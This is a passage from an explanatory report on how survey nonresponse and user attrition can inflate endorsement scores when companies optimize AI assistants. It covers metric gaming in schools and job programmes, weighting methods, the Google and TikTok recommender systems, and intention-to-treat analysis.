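Centres could also choose whom to admit. Barnow and Smith (2004) review the evidence in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* and conclude that performance targets mostly failed to increase the average benefit to participants but did encourage "cream skimming", or picking applicants who would do well anyway. Heckman and colleagues warn that a preference for job-ready applicants isn't proof of harm, since those applicants might also gain the most from training. They describe stronger evidence of harm from hospitals, where providers shifted towards patients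 who were less severely ill after health authorities began publishing report cards on hospitals' results. The researchers who studied this judged that patients were worse off overall.

Schools in Texas could change their scores even more directly. From 1993 the state rated each school by the share of its pupils who passed standardized tests, but it left out several groups, including pupils in special education and those absent on test day. If 78 of a school's 100 pupils would pass and the next rating required 80%, the school could reach it by excluding three who would fail.

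Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, found that exclusions rose moderately when a school had most to gain from them. In years when Hispanic or Black pupils lagged behind their schoolmates and threatened the school's rating, exclusion rates were up to 7% higher for Hispanic pupils and up to 14% higher for Black pupils. A strong short-term incentive made a school 11% more likely to increase its share of excluded pupils from one year to the next. The practice probably explains little of the large rise in Texas pass rates, since total exclusions fell after 1995, partly because the state tightened one of the exclusion categories.

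It could still do lasting damage to the pupils concerned. Education Next (2022) reports that low-scoring pupils in higher-performing Texas schools seeking a favourable rating were later less likely to have finished college and earned less. Schools in danger of falling below the minimum standard seem to have responded by teaching better, since their pupils were more likely to graduate from a four-year college and earned more at 25. A target may therefore lead one organization to improve and another to exclude people, perhaps depending on which is easier.

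Outsiders detected the exclusions by checking figures that the schools were not trying to raise. Cloaking Inequity's *Accountability Texas-style* (2012) reports that the gains on the Texas tests did not appear on another test that carried no rewards. Texas Observer's *El Paso's Bowie High School* recounts how public data showed that special education exemptions at one El Paso high school had risen from seven to 31 in a year. From 1999, Texas ratings included special education pupils who took the tests. Such fixes may not last, though. Courty describes a cycle in job training in which the federal agency set a measure, local managers learned to game it, and the agency replaced it with another that they might also game.

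None of these studies measured the endorsement score of a deployed AI assistant, so the case that optimization inflates such scores rests on arithmetic, simulations and examples of organizations whose staff acted knowingly. Meta and Slingshot AI selected for engagement and retention, not survey answers. Direct evidence would require a company to report how many people started, stayed and answered under each version, and to find out what those who left or didn't answer thought.

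### Would a company notice the missing users?

Companies might decide against launching version B because it loses more users. After 90 days, 5,850 of its 10,000 users remain, 21% fewer than version A's 7,400. Companies watch retention closely because users who leave stop paying. They can also measure it much more precisely than endorsement, since their logs cover all 10,000 starters and the survey has only 640 respondents. In a test with 10,000 people on each version, even a fall of two percentage points would be distinguishable from chance.

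A retention target helps when unhappy users leave and the company compares equal groups of starters. If the company rejects every version that keeps fewer people than version A, B fails and C, with 7,560 remaining users, passes. The company could also combine the two measures by counting favourable replies per starter, much as Nosko and Tadelis divided eBay sellers' positive ratings by all their sales. This gives 5.4% for version A, 4.95% for B and 5.76% for C, which ranks them correctly. The combined measure works only if endorsers are equally likely to stay and answer in every version, because a more prominent survey would also raise the figure.

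The target has to use a fixed version as its baseline. Suppose the company allows each release to keep up to 2% fewer people than the previous one if the score improves. After twelve releases it could be down to about 5,800 users, slightly fewer than with version B, even though no release broke the rule.

Growth can also hide losses if the company tracks its total number of users instead of the share of each month's new users who stay, because new sign-ups can replace those who leave. Version B would have as many users after 90 days as version A if sign-ups rose from 10,000 to about 12,650. In the retention models, this can continue for many months. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every month, and the product keeps 90% of one group and 50% of the other from month to month. The first group levels off at 10,000 users and the second at 2,000. The product grows from 2,000 users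 to 12,000, while the badly served group's share falls from half to a sixth. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers cases like this, in which one group begins to lose share while both are growing.

Retention also doesn't measure how many users stay but stop answering. Suppose the company adds daily streaks and a more complicated cancellation page to version B, which keeps another 1,550 people who would not endorse it. Version B then has 7,400 remaining users, as many as version A. If 5% of all its remaining non-endorsers still answer, the score drops to 80.2% and the company can see that something is wrong. If only 2% answer, perhaps because more of them have switched the survey off, the score is 91.0%. Version B then meets its retention target and beats version A's score, although true endorsement among starters is still 55%.

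Retention is more dangerous as a goal than as a minimum, because a goal gives the company a reason to keep people who wish they could stop. If the streaks and the cancellation page kept 2,700 of version B's 4,500 non-endorsers, version B would have 7,650 remaining users. It would then beat version C on retention alone, even though version C would have 900 more endorsers among its starters.

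## Weighting answers to stand for the people who are missing

A company whose survey has missed many users can try to correct the score by weighting, which counts some replies more heavily so that the people who answered also represent similar people who left or ignored the question. With perfect information about version A, weighting gives the true figure of 60%. Real companies have to estimate that information, and the estimates can go wrong when the product changes.

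### Matching the sample to known totals

Post-stratification is the simplest method. The company sorts users into groups by something it has recorded about all of them, calculates the score in each group, and averages those scores, weighting each by the group's share of all users.

The earlier product had 100 frequent users, 80% of whom would endorse it, and 300 occasional users, 40% of whom would. When the company emailed all 400, 20 frequent users and 15 occasional ones answered, and the score was 62.9% instead of the true 50%. Each frequent respondent represents 100 ÷ 20 = 5 users, and each occasional one represents 300 ÷ 15 = 20. The 16 favourable replies from frequent users therefore count as 80, and the 6 from occasional users count as 120. The weighted score is 200 out of 400, or 50%, without any reminders.

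Combining many traits makes the groups too small. Ten age bands, twenty countries and five subscription plans make 1,000 groups, more than version A's 640 replies. Raking avoids this by matching each trait separately. It adjusts the weights to match the totals for age, then country, then plan. Each adjustment can put the earlier totals slightly off, so raking repeats the cycle until they all match.

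The company also has to decide which population the weighted sample should resemble. The survey in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) covered 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Zou estimated the make-up of the AI-using population from adoption rates and census data, then raked the sample to match that population's age, education and industry. Matching the sample to all adults, as pollsters usually do, would have made it look more like people who don't use AI, because AI users are younger and better educated than other adults.

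If a company weights the respondents to its endorsement survey to match its current users, it will estimate the opinion of current users, however good the weights are. To estimate the opinion of everyone who started using the product, it has to weight them to match everyone who signed up. Zou's respondents had all used an assistant in the past month, so the results don't cover people who had tried one and given up.

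Weighting makes estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can move the result. Zou's full weights leave the 1,999 replies about as informative as 1,300 equally weighted ones. Weights that match only age and education leave them about as informative as 1,800.

### Weighting by the chance of an answer

Inverse probability weighting counts each answer in proportion to one over the probability of having obtained it. Let y again be a user's judgment and ρ the chance that the user stays, gets the question and answers it. The weighted score is

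sum of (y ÷ ρ) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ ρ)

where both sums cover only the people who answered. If 1,000 users each have a 2% chance of ending up in the data, about 20 of them will. Each of the 20 counts as 50 people, so together they count as 1,000 again.

Among users who stay in version A, endorsers have a 10% chance of answering and the others have a 5% chance, so their weights are 10 and 20. To represent everyone who started, the company also has to include the chance of staying. This lowers ρ to 0.09 for endorsers and 0.025 for the others, and raises their weights to 11.1 and 40.

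| | Replies | Weight for stayers | Stayers represented | Weight for starters | Starters represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would endorse | 540 | 10 | 5,400 | 11.1 | 6,000 |
| Would not | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Weighted score | | | 73.0% | | 60.0% |

Both results are exactly right, but the second has a margin of error of about 5.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the raw score. If 90 unfavourable replies happened to come in instead of 100, the estimate for starters would rise from 60% to 62.5%.

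A real company doesn't know these probabilities, so it has to estimate ρ from recorded traits. Its logs cover all 10,000 starters, so it can fit one model that uses people's first week to predict who will stay and another that predicts who will answer if asked, then multiply the two probabilities. The Pew Research Center also weights its standing panel in steps. According to *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, it starts from each person's chance of selection, then matches the panel to population figures to correct for people who declined to join or later left. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023) describes a free software package from Meta that automates post-stratification, raking and inverse probability weighting.

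Outcome regression fills in the missing judgments instead of weighting the known ones. The company uses the replies to estimate how judgments vary with recorded traits, predicts a judgment for every user, and averages the predictions. Doubly robust estimation combines this with weighting by adding the respondents' prediction errors, each weighted by one over that respondent's probability of answering. Suppose the company with 400 users wrongly predicts a 60% chance of endorsement for all of them. The 20 frequent respondents give 4 more endorsements than predicted, which counts as 20 after weighting, and the 15 occasional ones give 3 fewer, which counts as 60. The net correction is −40 out of 400, or −10 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the correct 50%. If the predictions are right and the weights wrong, the errors average out to zero and the estimate is again correct. The company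 needs only one of its two models to be right, but both usually rely on the same recorded traits.

### Identical records, different opinions

All these methods assume that judgments are missing at random, meaning that among users with the same recorded traits, whether someone answers is unrelated to their judgment. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) writes this assumption as Y ⊥ S | X, where Y is the outcome, S is whether a researcher appears in the sample, and X is the set of recorded traits. The survey team knew the field, publications, citations, career length and earlier AI use of every researcher they contacted, and used these to predict who would respond. The assumption would fail if, among chemists with the same recorded traits, those more excited about AI were more likely to answer.

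The same thing can happen with an assistant. Two people may live in the same country, pay for the same plan and use the assistant for the same number of hours. One is glad of it, while the other regrets the lost evenings and ignores the question because they would rather not think about them. The two look the same in the company's records, so after weighting, the satisfied user's reply will represent both.

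Suppose the company behind version A records whether people had used AI before they signed up, and weights the replies so that those who had make up the same share as they did among everyone who started using version A.

| | Experienced | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Starters | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Would endorse | 3,600 (72%) | 2,400 (48%) |
| Favourable replies | 324 | 216 |
| Other replies | 35 | 65 |
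| Score in the group | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Weight of each reply | 13.9 | 17.8 |

The weighted score is 83.6%. Weighting removes only 0.8 points of the 24.4-point error, because within each group endorsers are still 3.6 times as likely as non-endorsers to end up in the data. The weighted sample has the correct shares of experienced users and beginners, so a company that checked those shares against its records would not detect the remaining error.

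The replies can't reveal the problem either, because Version A's 540 favourable and 100 unfavourable replies from 7,400 stayers fit every row of the following table.

| Share of stayers who would endorse | Endorsers who answer | Others who answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.6% | 2.7% |
| 73.0% (true) | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 84.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 8.1% | 13.5% |

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe the problem as having two equations for three unknowns. They tested several corrections on 10,232 chatbot answers in 18 topics. They treated GPT-4's ratings as the truth, by which 62.5% of the answers were good, and then simulated users who rated only some of the answers. When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, weighting by topic brought the estimate within 0.2 points of the truth. When dissatisfied users were also up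 to ten times as likely to respond, the unweighted average was 26.2% and the weighted average was 37.9%, which is 24.6 points too low.

They did better by adding assumptions about who responds, mainly that dissatisfied users respond about 2.5 times as often as satisfied ones. This raised the estimate to 54.8%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. But the assumption was close to what they had built into the simulation, where the typical ratio was about 3. When they removed that difference in response rates, the method missed by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average. In version A, non-endorsers answer less often than endorsers, so assuming the opposite would give 93.1% for stayers, which is further from 73.0% than the raw 84.4% is.

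Morandi and Viswanathan advise companies to set the ratio from their own counts of positive and negative feedback. However, their shortcut assumes that about half of all interactions are good, which for version A leads to the 50% row of the table. They keep the assumptions loose to allow for such errors, which is one reason the interval is so wide.

The 1936 *Literary Digest* poll may have had the same problem. The magazine polled 10 million people, got about 2.4 million replies, and predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won easily. The magazine had drawn its sample from lists that left out many poorer voters. But Sarig and colleagues cite research suggesting that most of the error came from nonresponse, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to mail back their answers. Weighting by income might have corrected for the missing poorer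 voters, but not for this difference in willingness to respond.

### Users whom nobody can represent

Weighting also requires positivity, which means that every kind of user must have some chance of being observed. Suppose every non-endorser leaves version A before the survey. The company gets 540 replies, all favourable, and the score is 100% whatever the weights. The 4,000 non-endorsers have a ρ of zero, so their weight, 1/ρ, is undefined. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey of people in the United States, which can't represent Canadians however much the researchers know about both populations.

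A setting can make positivity fail in a product survey. If an organization turns off Claude Code's session survey for its staff, none of them can answer, and replies from people elsewhere can represent them only if their opinions are similar. A company can find such gaps by looking for groups with no respondents, unless the missing group is defined by opinion. For example, if all the dissatisfied beginners leave and the satisfied ones stay, the records still show beginners answering.

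Very low probabilities cause almost as much trouble as zero probabilities. Suppose that 1% of version A's non-endorsers stay and 5% of those answer. The company should expect two unfavourable replies on average, each with a weight of 2,000. If it gets two, the estimate is the correct 60%. If it gets one, the estimate is 75%, and if it gets four, 43%. About one time in seven it will get none, and the estimate will be 100%.

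Many companies therefore limit the size of weights. If version A's company capped weights at 20, the 100 unfavourable replies would represent 2,000 starters instead of 4,000, and the estimate would be 75%. The cap makes the result steadier but moves it back towards the opinion of the people most likely to answer.

### Google's satisfaction model

The best-documented use of weighting in a commercial product is in a Google recommender system. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, studied a survey that asks users to rate an item they recently consumed. Users answer about 2% of these surveys. A neural network trained on the answers predicts how satisfied each user would be with each item, and the recommender uses the predictions in its ranking. If the network learns mainly from people who like answering surveys,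 the recommender may serve everyone else badly.

Christakopoulou and colleagues found that response rates were higher where ratings were higher. They therefore extended the network to make two predictions from the same information about the user, the item and the situation. One part predicts the rating and is trained only on answered surveys, while the other predicts whether the user will answer and is trained on all surveys shown to users. During training, each answered survey is weighted in proportion to the inverse of its predicted chance of being answered.

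The second part learned poorly at first because there were 49 unanswered surveys for every answered one. It became more accurate when Christakopoulou and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of both and then scaled its predictions back to the true response rate. They also clipped the weights at the values for the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rate. If those percentiles were 1% and 3%, for example, every weight would lie between 33 and 100. A survey with a 0.2% chance of an answer should have a weight of 500 but would get 100. They acknowledge that clipping makes the results more stable but leaves some bias.

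They then compared predicted ratings with actual ones. Weighting reduced the error for surveys with a low predicted chance of an answer, and did not increase it for those with a high chance. In a live test, the new model also reduced unsatisfying experiences overall, most of all in the groups of users with the lowest response rates, although such experiences rose slightly in the group that responded most. This trade-off is plausible because weighting makes reluctant respondents count for more in the network's training and eager ones for less.

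The error test needs an actual rating, so it covers only the 2% of surveys that users answered and can't show whether the model works for people who never answer. A reluctant user who answered this time may be happier than similar users who didn't. If so, the model would overestimate silent users' satisfaction, and its measured error could still fall.

Christakopoulou and colleagues treat survey answers as the truth about satisfaction throughout, and they don't explain how they measured unsatisfying experiences in the live test. If the measure came from survey answers, it could also have improved because dissatisfied users answered less often. They formed the groups by assigning users to buckets at random and then sorting the buckets by response rate, so some of the differences in response rate must be chance. The test is good evidence that weighting changed the recommendations, but weaker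 evidence that it helped the people missing from the survey.

### A similar system at TikTok

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok uses the same idea with surveys that appear between videos. One survey asks whether people liked a video, and another whether it was appropriate for the platform. TikTok weights the answers using a separate model that predicts who will submit one, based heavily on how many surveys the person has submitted before.

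Yu and colleagues report results for the quarter of users with the lowest predicted willingness to answer. For the satisfaction survey, they measured how often the model gave a disliked video a higher risk score than one the user did not dislike. Guessing would score 0.5, and weighting raised the model's score from 0.71 to 0.855. For complaints about sexual content, the model predicted 74% fewer complaints than these users made without weighting, and 46% fewer with it. As at Google, these tests include only reluctant users who did answer.

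In live tests, the share of survey replies that called a video sexual fell by 1.44%, and the share that called one inappropriate fell by 3.53%. Yu and colleagues also calculated a "debiased" rate of sexual content by weighting each reply by one over its predicted chance of submission. This rate fell by 3.9%, which they take as confirming that their method works. But the weights come from the same model they used in training. If that model mispredicts who answers, the debiased rate has the same error as the system it is supposed to check.

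The figures for reports and dislikes are more convincing, because people can use those buttons without answering a survey. After TikTok launched the full system, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The system included improvements besides weighting, so it isn't clear how much weighting contributed. Reporting a video is also voluntary, and someone who has deleted the app can't do it.

To test weighting properly, researchers need ratings that users did not choose to give. Saito's *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2020) used such data from Yahoo's music service. About 15,400 people had rated songs of their own choice, and 5,400 of them also rated ten songs that Yahoo picked at random. Saito trained models on the self-chosen ratings and tested them on the random ones. Without weighting, the predictions were off by 1.13 stars on average.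 Four sets of weights that Saito estimated from the self-chosen ratings alone gave errors between 1.06 and 1.17, and three of the four made the predictions slightly worse. Weights that also used random ratings cut the error to 0.80.

On a second dataset, of coat ratings, the choice of weights made much less difference because the self-chosen and random ratings were already more alike. Weighting helped most where the bias was large and the researchers had some unbiased data. Most companies have no such data for endorsement surveys, but they could learn something about nonrespondents by randomly varying the incentive to answer.

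### When a new version changes the probabilities

A new version of the product can change how likely people are to stay and answer, so a company that optimizes its score can't assume that weights from one version will work for the next.

There is some evidence that versions change these probabilities. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a ranking model that Meta trained on survey answers about whether videos matched people's interests. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and retention improved. Some people who rated videos under the new model would therefore have left under the old one. They may be less enthusiastic than users who would have stayed anyway, so including them could have made the improvement in ratings look smaller. Meta weights its survey data for sampling and nonresponse,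 but lists reducing bias in survey sampling and delivery as future work.

The chance of feedback can change too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that some chatbot responses are more likely than others to prompt feedback. If a new version of a chatbot writes different responses, users may therefore give feedback on a different selection of its responses.

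Huang, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2021), in *It Is Different When Items Are Older*, showed how weights that ignore such changes cause bias. They studied film ratings, where both the number of ratings and the average rating change as a film ages. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of rating a film in its first year and a 10% chance in its second. The chance of a rating in at least one of the years is 55%, and the older methods divide every rating by this single figure. On average, the first year's opinion then counts as 0.91 (50 ÷ 55) and the second year's as 0.18 (10 ÷ 55), although both should count as 1. Huang and colleagues proved that using a separate probability for each period removes the bias if the probabilities are accurate.

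For an endorsement survey, each product version is like a new period. Suppose the company somehow knows version A's true weights of 11.1 and 40, and keeps using them for version B, which drives unhappy users away, and version C, which is the real improvement. Version B's 495 favourable replies then count as 5,500 people and its 45 other replies as 1,800, giving a weighted score of 75.3%. Version C scores 64.0%, which is correct, but the company will still choose B.

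The company could notice a problem because B's weights add up to 7,300 people instead of 10,000. It could also divide the 5,500 by the known number of starters, which gives the true 55%. But that works only because B's endorsers stay and answer at the same rates as A's. If 12% of them answered instead of 10%, their 594 favourable replies would count as 6,600, and version B would appear to beat version C by 66% to 64%.

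Morandi and Viswanathan are more optimistic. They argue that response habits depend on the feedback buttons, not on the system that users are judging, so a company can keep its assumptions about those habits from one model version to the next as long as the buttons stay the same. A stable design does remove one source of change, but someone who has just become angry with an assistant may be more or less willing to press a button than before, and someone who has left can't press it at all.

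The company can refit its model for every version, since its logs record who stayed and who answered each time. This works well when the mix of users changes in ways the company has recorded. Suppose an advertising campaign brings in 8,000 beginners and 2,000 experienced users instead of 5,000 of each. Version A's raw score falls from 84.4% to 80.1%, although the product is the same. If the company weights both sets of replies to match the original mix, it gets 83.6% both times.

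Refitting can't correct for changes that the records don't show. Suppose the 500 endorsers version B loses are all beginners, and version C gains 200 endorsers in each group. The last column shows the results after weighting the replies to match starters on earlier experience with AI, using a new model for each version.

| Version | True endorsement | Raw score | Using version A's true weights | Refitted on experience |
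|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 84.4% | 60.0% | 83.6% |
| B | 55% | 91.7% | 75.3% | 90.3% |
| C | 64% | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.8% |

The refitted models correctly describe how often experienced users and beginners end up in the data, but version B still wins because it has lost the people in both groups who disliked it. Refitting does stop a version from winning just by driving away beginners, but selection then favours versions that lose unhappy users whom the records can't distinguish from happy ones.

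A company could improve its weights by recording traits that closely track users' opinions of the product, such as repeated failures in the first week. But the product can change these traits too. If daily streaks get reluctant users to open the assistant every day, weighting by frequency of use will group them with enthusiasts and use the enthusiasts' replies to represent them. Traits from before someone started using the product avoid this problem, but they are usually worse predictors of what the person will think of it.

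Refitting also takes time and data. A company must wait 90 days to learn which new users stay that long, so if it releases a version every month, its latest model of who stays will always describe an older version. Slingshot AI's trials of about 48 hours would be far too short to provide this data. If the company divides its users among twenty candidate versions, it has fewer replies per version for estimating the weights, and the version with the highest weighted score is more likely to have come first by chance.

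## Intention-to-treat analysis of surveys in randomized tests

When a company assigns users to product versions at random, the groups differ at first only by chance, even in traits the company doesn't record. Weighting can't achieve this. The company loses this advantage if it compares only the users who stayed or answered. Intention-to-treat analysis preserves it by comparing everyone assigned to each version, including those who stopped using it. Medical researchers developed the method to deal with patients who never received their assigned treatment or stopped it partway.

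### Patients who never had the operation

*Trial analysis by treatment allocated or by treatment received?* (Chalmers, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a whooping cough vaccine trial that Joseph Bell began in Virginia in 1936. Bell randomly divided children into two groups and offered the vaccine to one. Families could refuse it or get another vaccine elsewhere. Bell still compared the original groups, because removing the unvaccinated children from one group would have undone the randomization.

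The statistician Peter Armitage explained the danger of such removals at a conference in Vienna in 1959, according to the second part of Chalmers and colleagues' history. In a trial of surgery against radiotherapy for cancer, surgeons will discover during the operation that some patients are inoperable. Suppose each group has 100 patients, of whom 20 are inoperable and die, while half of the other 80 survive whichever treatment they get. Both groups then have a survival rate of 40%. If the researchers drop the inoperable patients from the surgery group, its rate rises to 50%. They can't drop the same kind of patient from the radiotherapy group, because they can't identify those patients without operating.

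Austin Bradford Hill, who chaired the conference, included the rule in the 1961 edition of a widely used textbook, writing that researchers may have to measure "the intention to treat in a given way". A later trial of heart bypass surgery shows how much the choice can matter. The table gives deaths within two years.

| Patients compared | Medicine | Surgery | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
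| Everyone, as assigned | 29 of 373 (7.8%) | 21 of 395 (5.3%) | 2.5 points | 0.17 |
| Only those who had their assigned treatment | 27 of 323 (8.4%) | 15 of 369 (4.1%) | 4.3 points | 0.018 |
| Everyone, by the treatment they had | 33 of 349 (9.5%) | 17 of 419 (4.1%) | 5.4 points | 0.003 |

Of the 395 patients assigned to surgery, 26 did not have it, and 6 of those 26 died. Leaving these 26 out makes surgery look better than it was, and counting them as medical patients makes it look better still. The difference could easily be due to chance only when researchers compare all patients by the treatment they were assigned.

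People who stick with a treatment can differ greatly from those who don't, even when the treatment does nothing. The Coronary Drug Project, a trial in heart attack survivors, gave 2,787 men a placebo. Five-year survival was 10.9 percentage points higher among those who took at least 80% of their pills than among the rest. In 1980, the trial's researchers could not remove the gap by adjusting for the men's recorded traits, and some people concluded that only intention-to-treat results should be trusted.

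In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2018) showed that this conclusion was too strong. They used 39 traits measured at the start of the trial, updated most of them at visits every four months, and weighted the men by their probability of taking the pills. The estimated gap shrank to between −0.7 and 4.5 points, depending on the model, with wide margins of error. But their data included blood pressure, electrocardiograms and other signs that help predict death. Few companies record anything that predicts a user's opinion of a product nearly as well.

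Critics of the rule include Richard Feinman, who called it "counter-intuitive if not completely irrational" to include people who are not in the experiment. Suppose only 20% of the users assigned to a new version ever open its new feature, and the feature raises endorsement among them by 10 points. The intention-to-treat effect is then 2 points, which understates the feature's effect on people who use it. Armitage's answer was that doctors choose between policies, such as operating if possible or giving radiotherapy. A company deciding whether to release the feature to everyone is also choosing a policy, and it can expect the release to raise endorsement by 2 points across all users.

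### Keeping everyone in the denominator

In a product test, the company records each user's group at assignment and never changes the list. Users who cancel on the second day, switch back to the old version or never open the app again stay in the denominator. The company has to keep at least each user's assigned version and cancellation date, even if it deletes the rest of a closed account's records.

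Armitage considered an exclusion safe only if the reason for it was equally likely to arise in every group. By this standard, a company can remove accounts it identified as fake before the test. It can't remove people who have had fewer than five sessions since the test began, because a bad version of the product may have caused the low use.

The next table applies the rule to the three versions from the earlier example, with 10,000 users assigned to each. Version B drives unhappy users away, and version C is the real improvement.

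| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left within 90 days, of everyone assigned | 26.0% | 41.5% | 24.4% |
| Endorse, of everyone assigned | 60.0% | 55.0% | 64.0% |
| Endorse, of those who stayed | 73.0% | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Endorse, of those who answered | 84.4% | 91.7% | 86.5% |

The company can calculate the first row exactly, because its logs record whether each of the 10,000 people left. The rule works for outcomes like this, and here it puts the versions in the right order. To calculate the second row, the company would need judgments from people who left or never answered. Getting an answer from every user who stayed would increase the error. Version B's apparent lead over version A would grow from 7.3 points to 11.6, although B is really 5 points behind.

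Randomization doesn't cancel the bias either, even if a new version doesn't change users' habits. Endorsers stay and answer at the same rates in version A as in version C, and so do non-endorsers. Yet the scores differ by only 2.1 points, while true endorsement differs by 4. Respondents to version A are already so favourable that a real improvement raises the score by less than its true size.

### Whose outcomes count, and where they come from

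*Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data* (Chaplin and Dwan, 2024) distinguishes the principle of analysing people in the group to which they were assigned from the principle of having outcomes for everyone assigned. Some researchers use "intention-to-treat" for both together and some for only one. A company could therefore count 640 replies under the version to which the respondents were assigned and call the result an intention-to-treat analysis, even though the other 9,360 of the 10,000 people assigned to that version did not reply.

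In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied people who believed conspiracy theories about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. They randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued against those beliefs or to one of two control groups. About a month later, they asked the participants about a different attack. In an intention-to-treat analysis of the 872 people who returned, each kept in their original group, they found no significant effect on beliefs about the new attack. They also found some evidence that returning was related to people's group and to what they believed after the first session, which keeping people in their original groups could not correct for.

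When outcomes are missing, researchers must fill them in or assume they don't matter. *Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions*, which applies its methods to a trial of an online alcohol programme, points out that every such analysis depends on assumptions that are at least partly untestable. Chaplin and Dwan give the example of migraine patients who skip their last visit because the treatment isn't helping, so their results are not missing at random. The same is true of the missing survey answers of people who abandon version B.

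A simple way to handle missing outcomes is to count them all as bad. In a product test, this gives the number of favourable replies per starter, as calculated earlier for the three versions. The denominators are right, but this is an absurd estimate of endorsement because it assumes that nobody who didn't reply endorses the product.

In 1959, Louis Lasagna and Paul Meier wrote that the only wholly satisfactory way to deal with the loss of patients from a trial was to avoid it. They gave the example of a report in which 15 patients did not complete one treatment and 2 did not complete the other, leaving 113 for analysis. They warned that such a study is not equivalent to one that began with 113 patients and lost none.

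### Google's simulation with no true effect

Yildiz and colleagues worked out what a company can estimate when it runs a randomized test but many users ignore the survey. They distinguish the effect on all users from the effect on treated respondents, meaning people who received the new version and answered the survey.

To estimate the effect on all users, the company estimates the average opinion of everyone assigned to each version and subtracts the old version's average from the new one's. Because random assignment makes both groups represent the same population, the company can treat the two estimates as separate missing-data problems. However, it has to infer the opinions of everyone who didn't answer.

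The company already has treated respondents' opinions of the new version, B, so it needs to estimate only what they would have thought of the old version, A. It can do this by finding similar people who answered under A. This requires weaker assumptions, but the result may be a poor guide to the effect on all users. Of the 540 people who answer under B, 495 endorse it. If B changed the minds of only the 500 endorsers it lost, and they left the product and answered the survey at the same rates as B's other non-endorsers, about 500 of the 540 would have endorsed A. The effect on these respondents is therefore −0.9 points, compared with −5 points for all users, because most of the people B disappointed are not among the respondents.

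The simulation tests how well different methods estimate the two effects. Users' opinions depend on two traits, one that raises satisfaction and one that lowers it. In both versions, the trait that lowers satisfaction also makes people less likely to answer. In the new version, the trait that raises satisfaction also makes people more likely to answer. Opinions don't differ between the versions, so the correct estimate is always zero. Response rates are 15% and 9%, and the new version's lead of about 7 points among respondents comes entirely from differences in who answers.

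Yildiz and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated tests, each with 10,000 users. They first gave the methods the two true traits, then only distorted versions in which, for example, one recorded number combines both traits. A real company is in a similar position if it records how often people use a product but not why. The table shows each method's median error in percentage points.

| Method | All users, true traits | All users, distorted traits | Treated respondents, true traits | Treated respondents, distorted traits |
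|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Outcome regression | 6.1 | 10 | 7.8 | 12 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 5.8 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Doubly robust | 6.1 | 9.6 | – | – |
| Adversarial balancing | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Regression with the traits as controls | – | – | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Entropy balancing | – | – | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Adversarial balancing adjusts the weights until a classifier can no longer distinguish the weighted respondents from the group they should represent. Entropy balancing matches the average traits of the two groups while keeping the weights as even as possible.

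With the true traits, outcome regression's estimates for all users had a bias of less than 0.1 points over 5,000 tests, compared with about 0.2 points for the doubly robust method. But a company runs a test only once, and in a single test both methods were typically wrong by about 6 points, nearly as much as the plain comparison. With distorted traits, they usually did worse than no correction. Adversarial balancing had the smallest typical error for all users, although it still showed a gain of about 3 points where there was none.

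The effect on treated respondents was easier to estimate. An ordinary regression did almost as well as entropy balancing, and Yildiz and colleagues conclude that more complicated methods are not necessarily better. With distorted traits, a few of the estimates from inverse probability weighting were so extreme that its average error reached 33 points, although the method looks acceptable in the table.

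These results come from a favourable case, in which every simulated user stays with the product and the two traits fully explain the link between opinions and answering. In version B, many users leave, and whether they leave depends on the opinion itself. A company facing both problems should expect larger errors than the table shows.

### Enthusiasts who refuse to go without

Selection can also make a product look worse than it is. METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, had this problem when it repeated an experiment on whether AI tools speed up programmers (METR, 2026). Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first experiment, with tools from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

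The second experiment began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before. METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some of those most enthusiastic about AI declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

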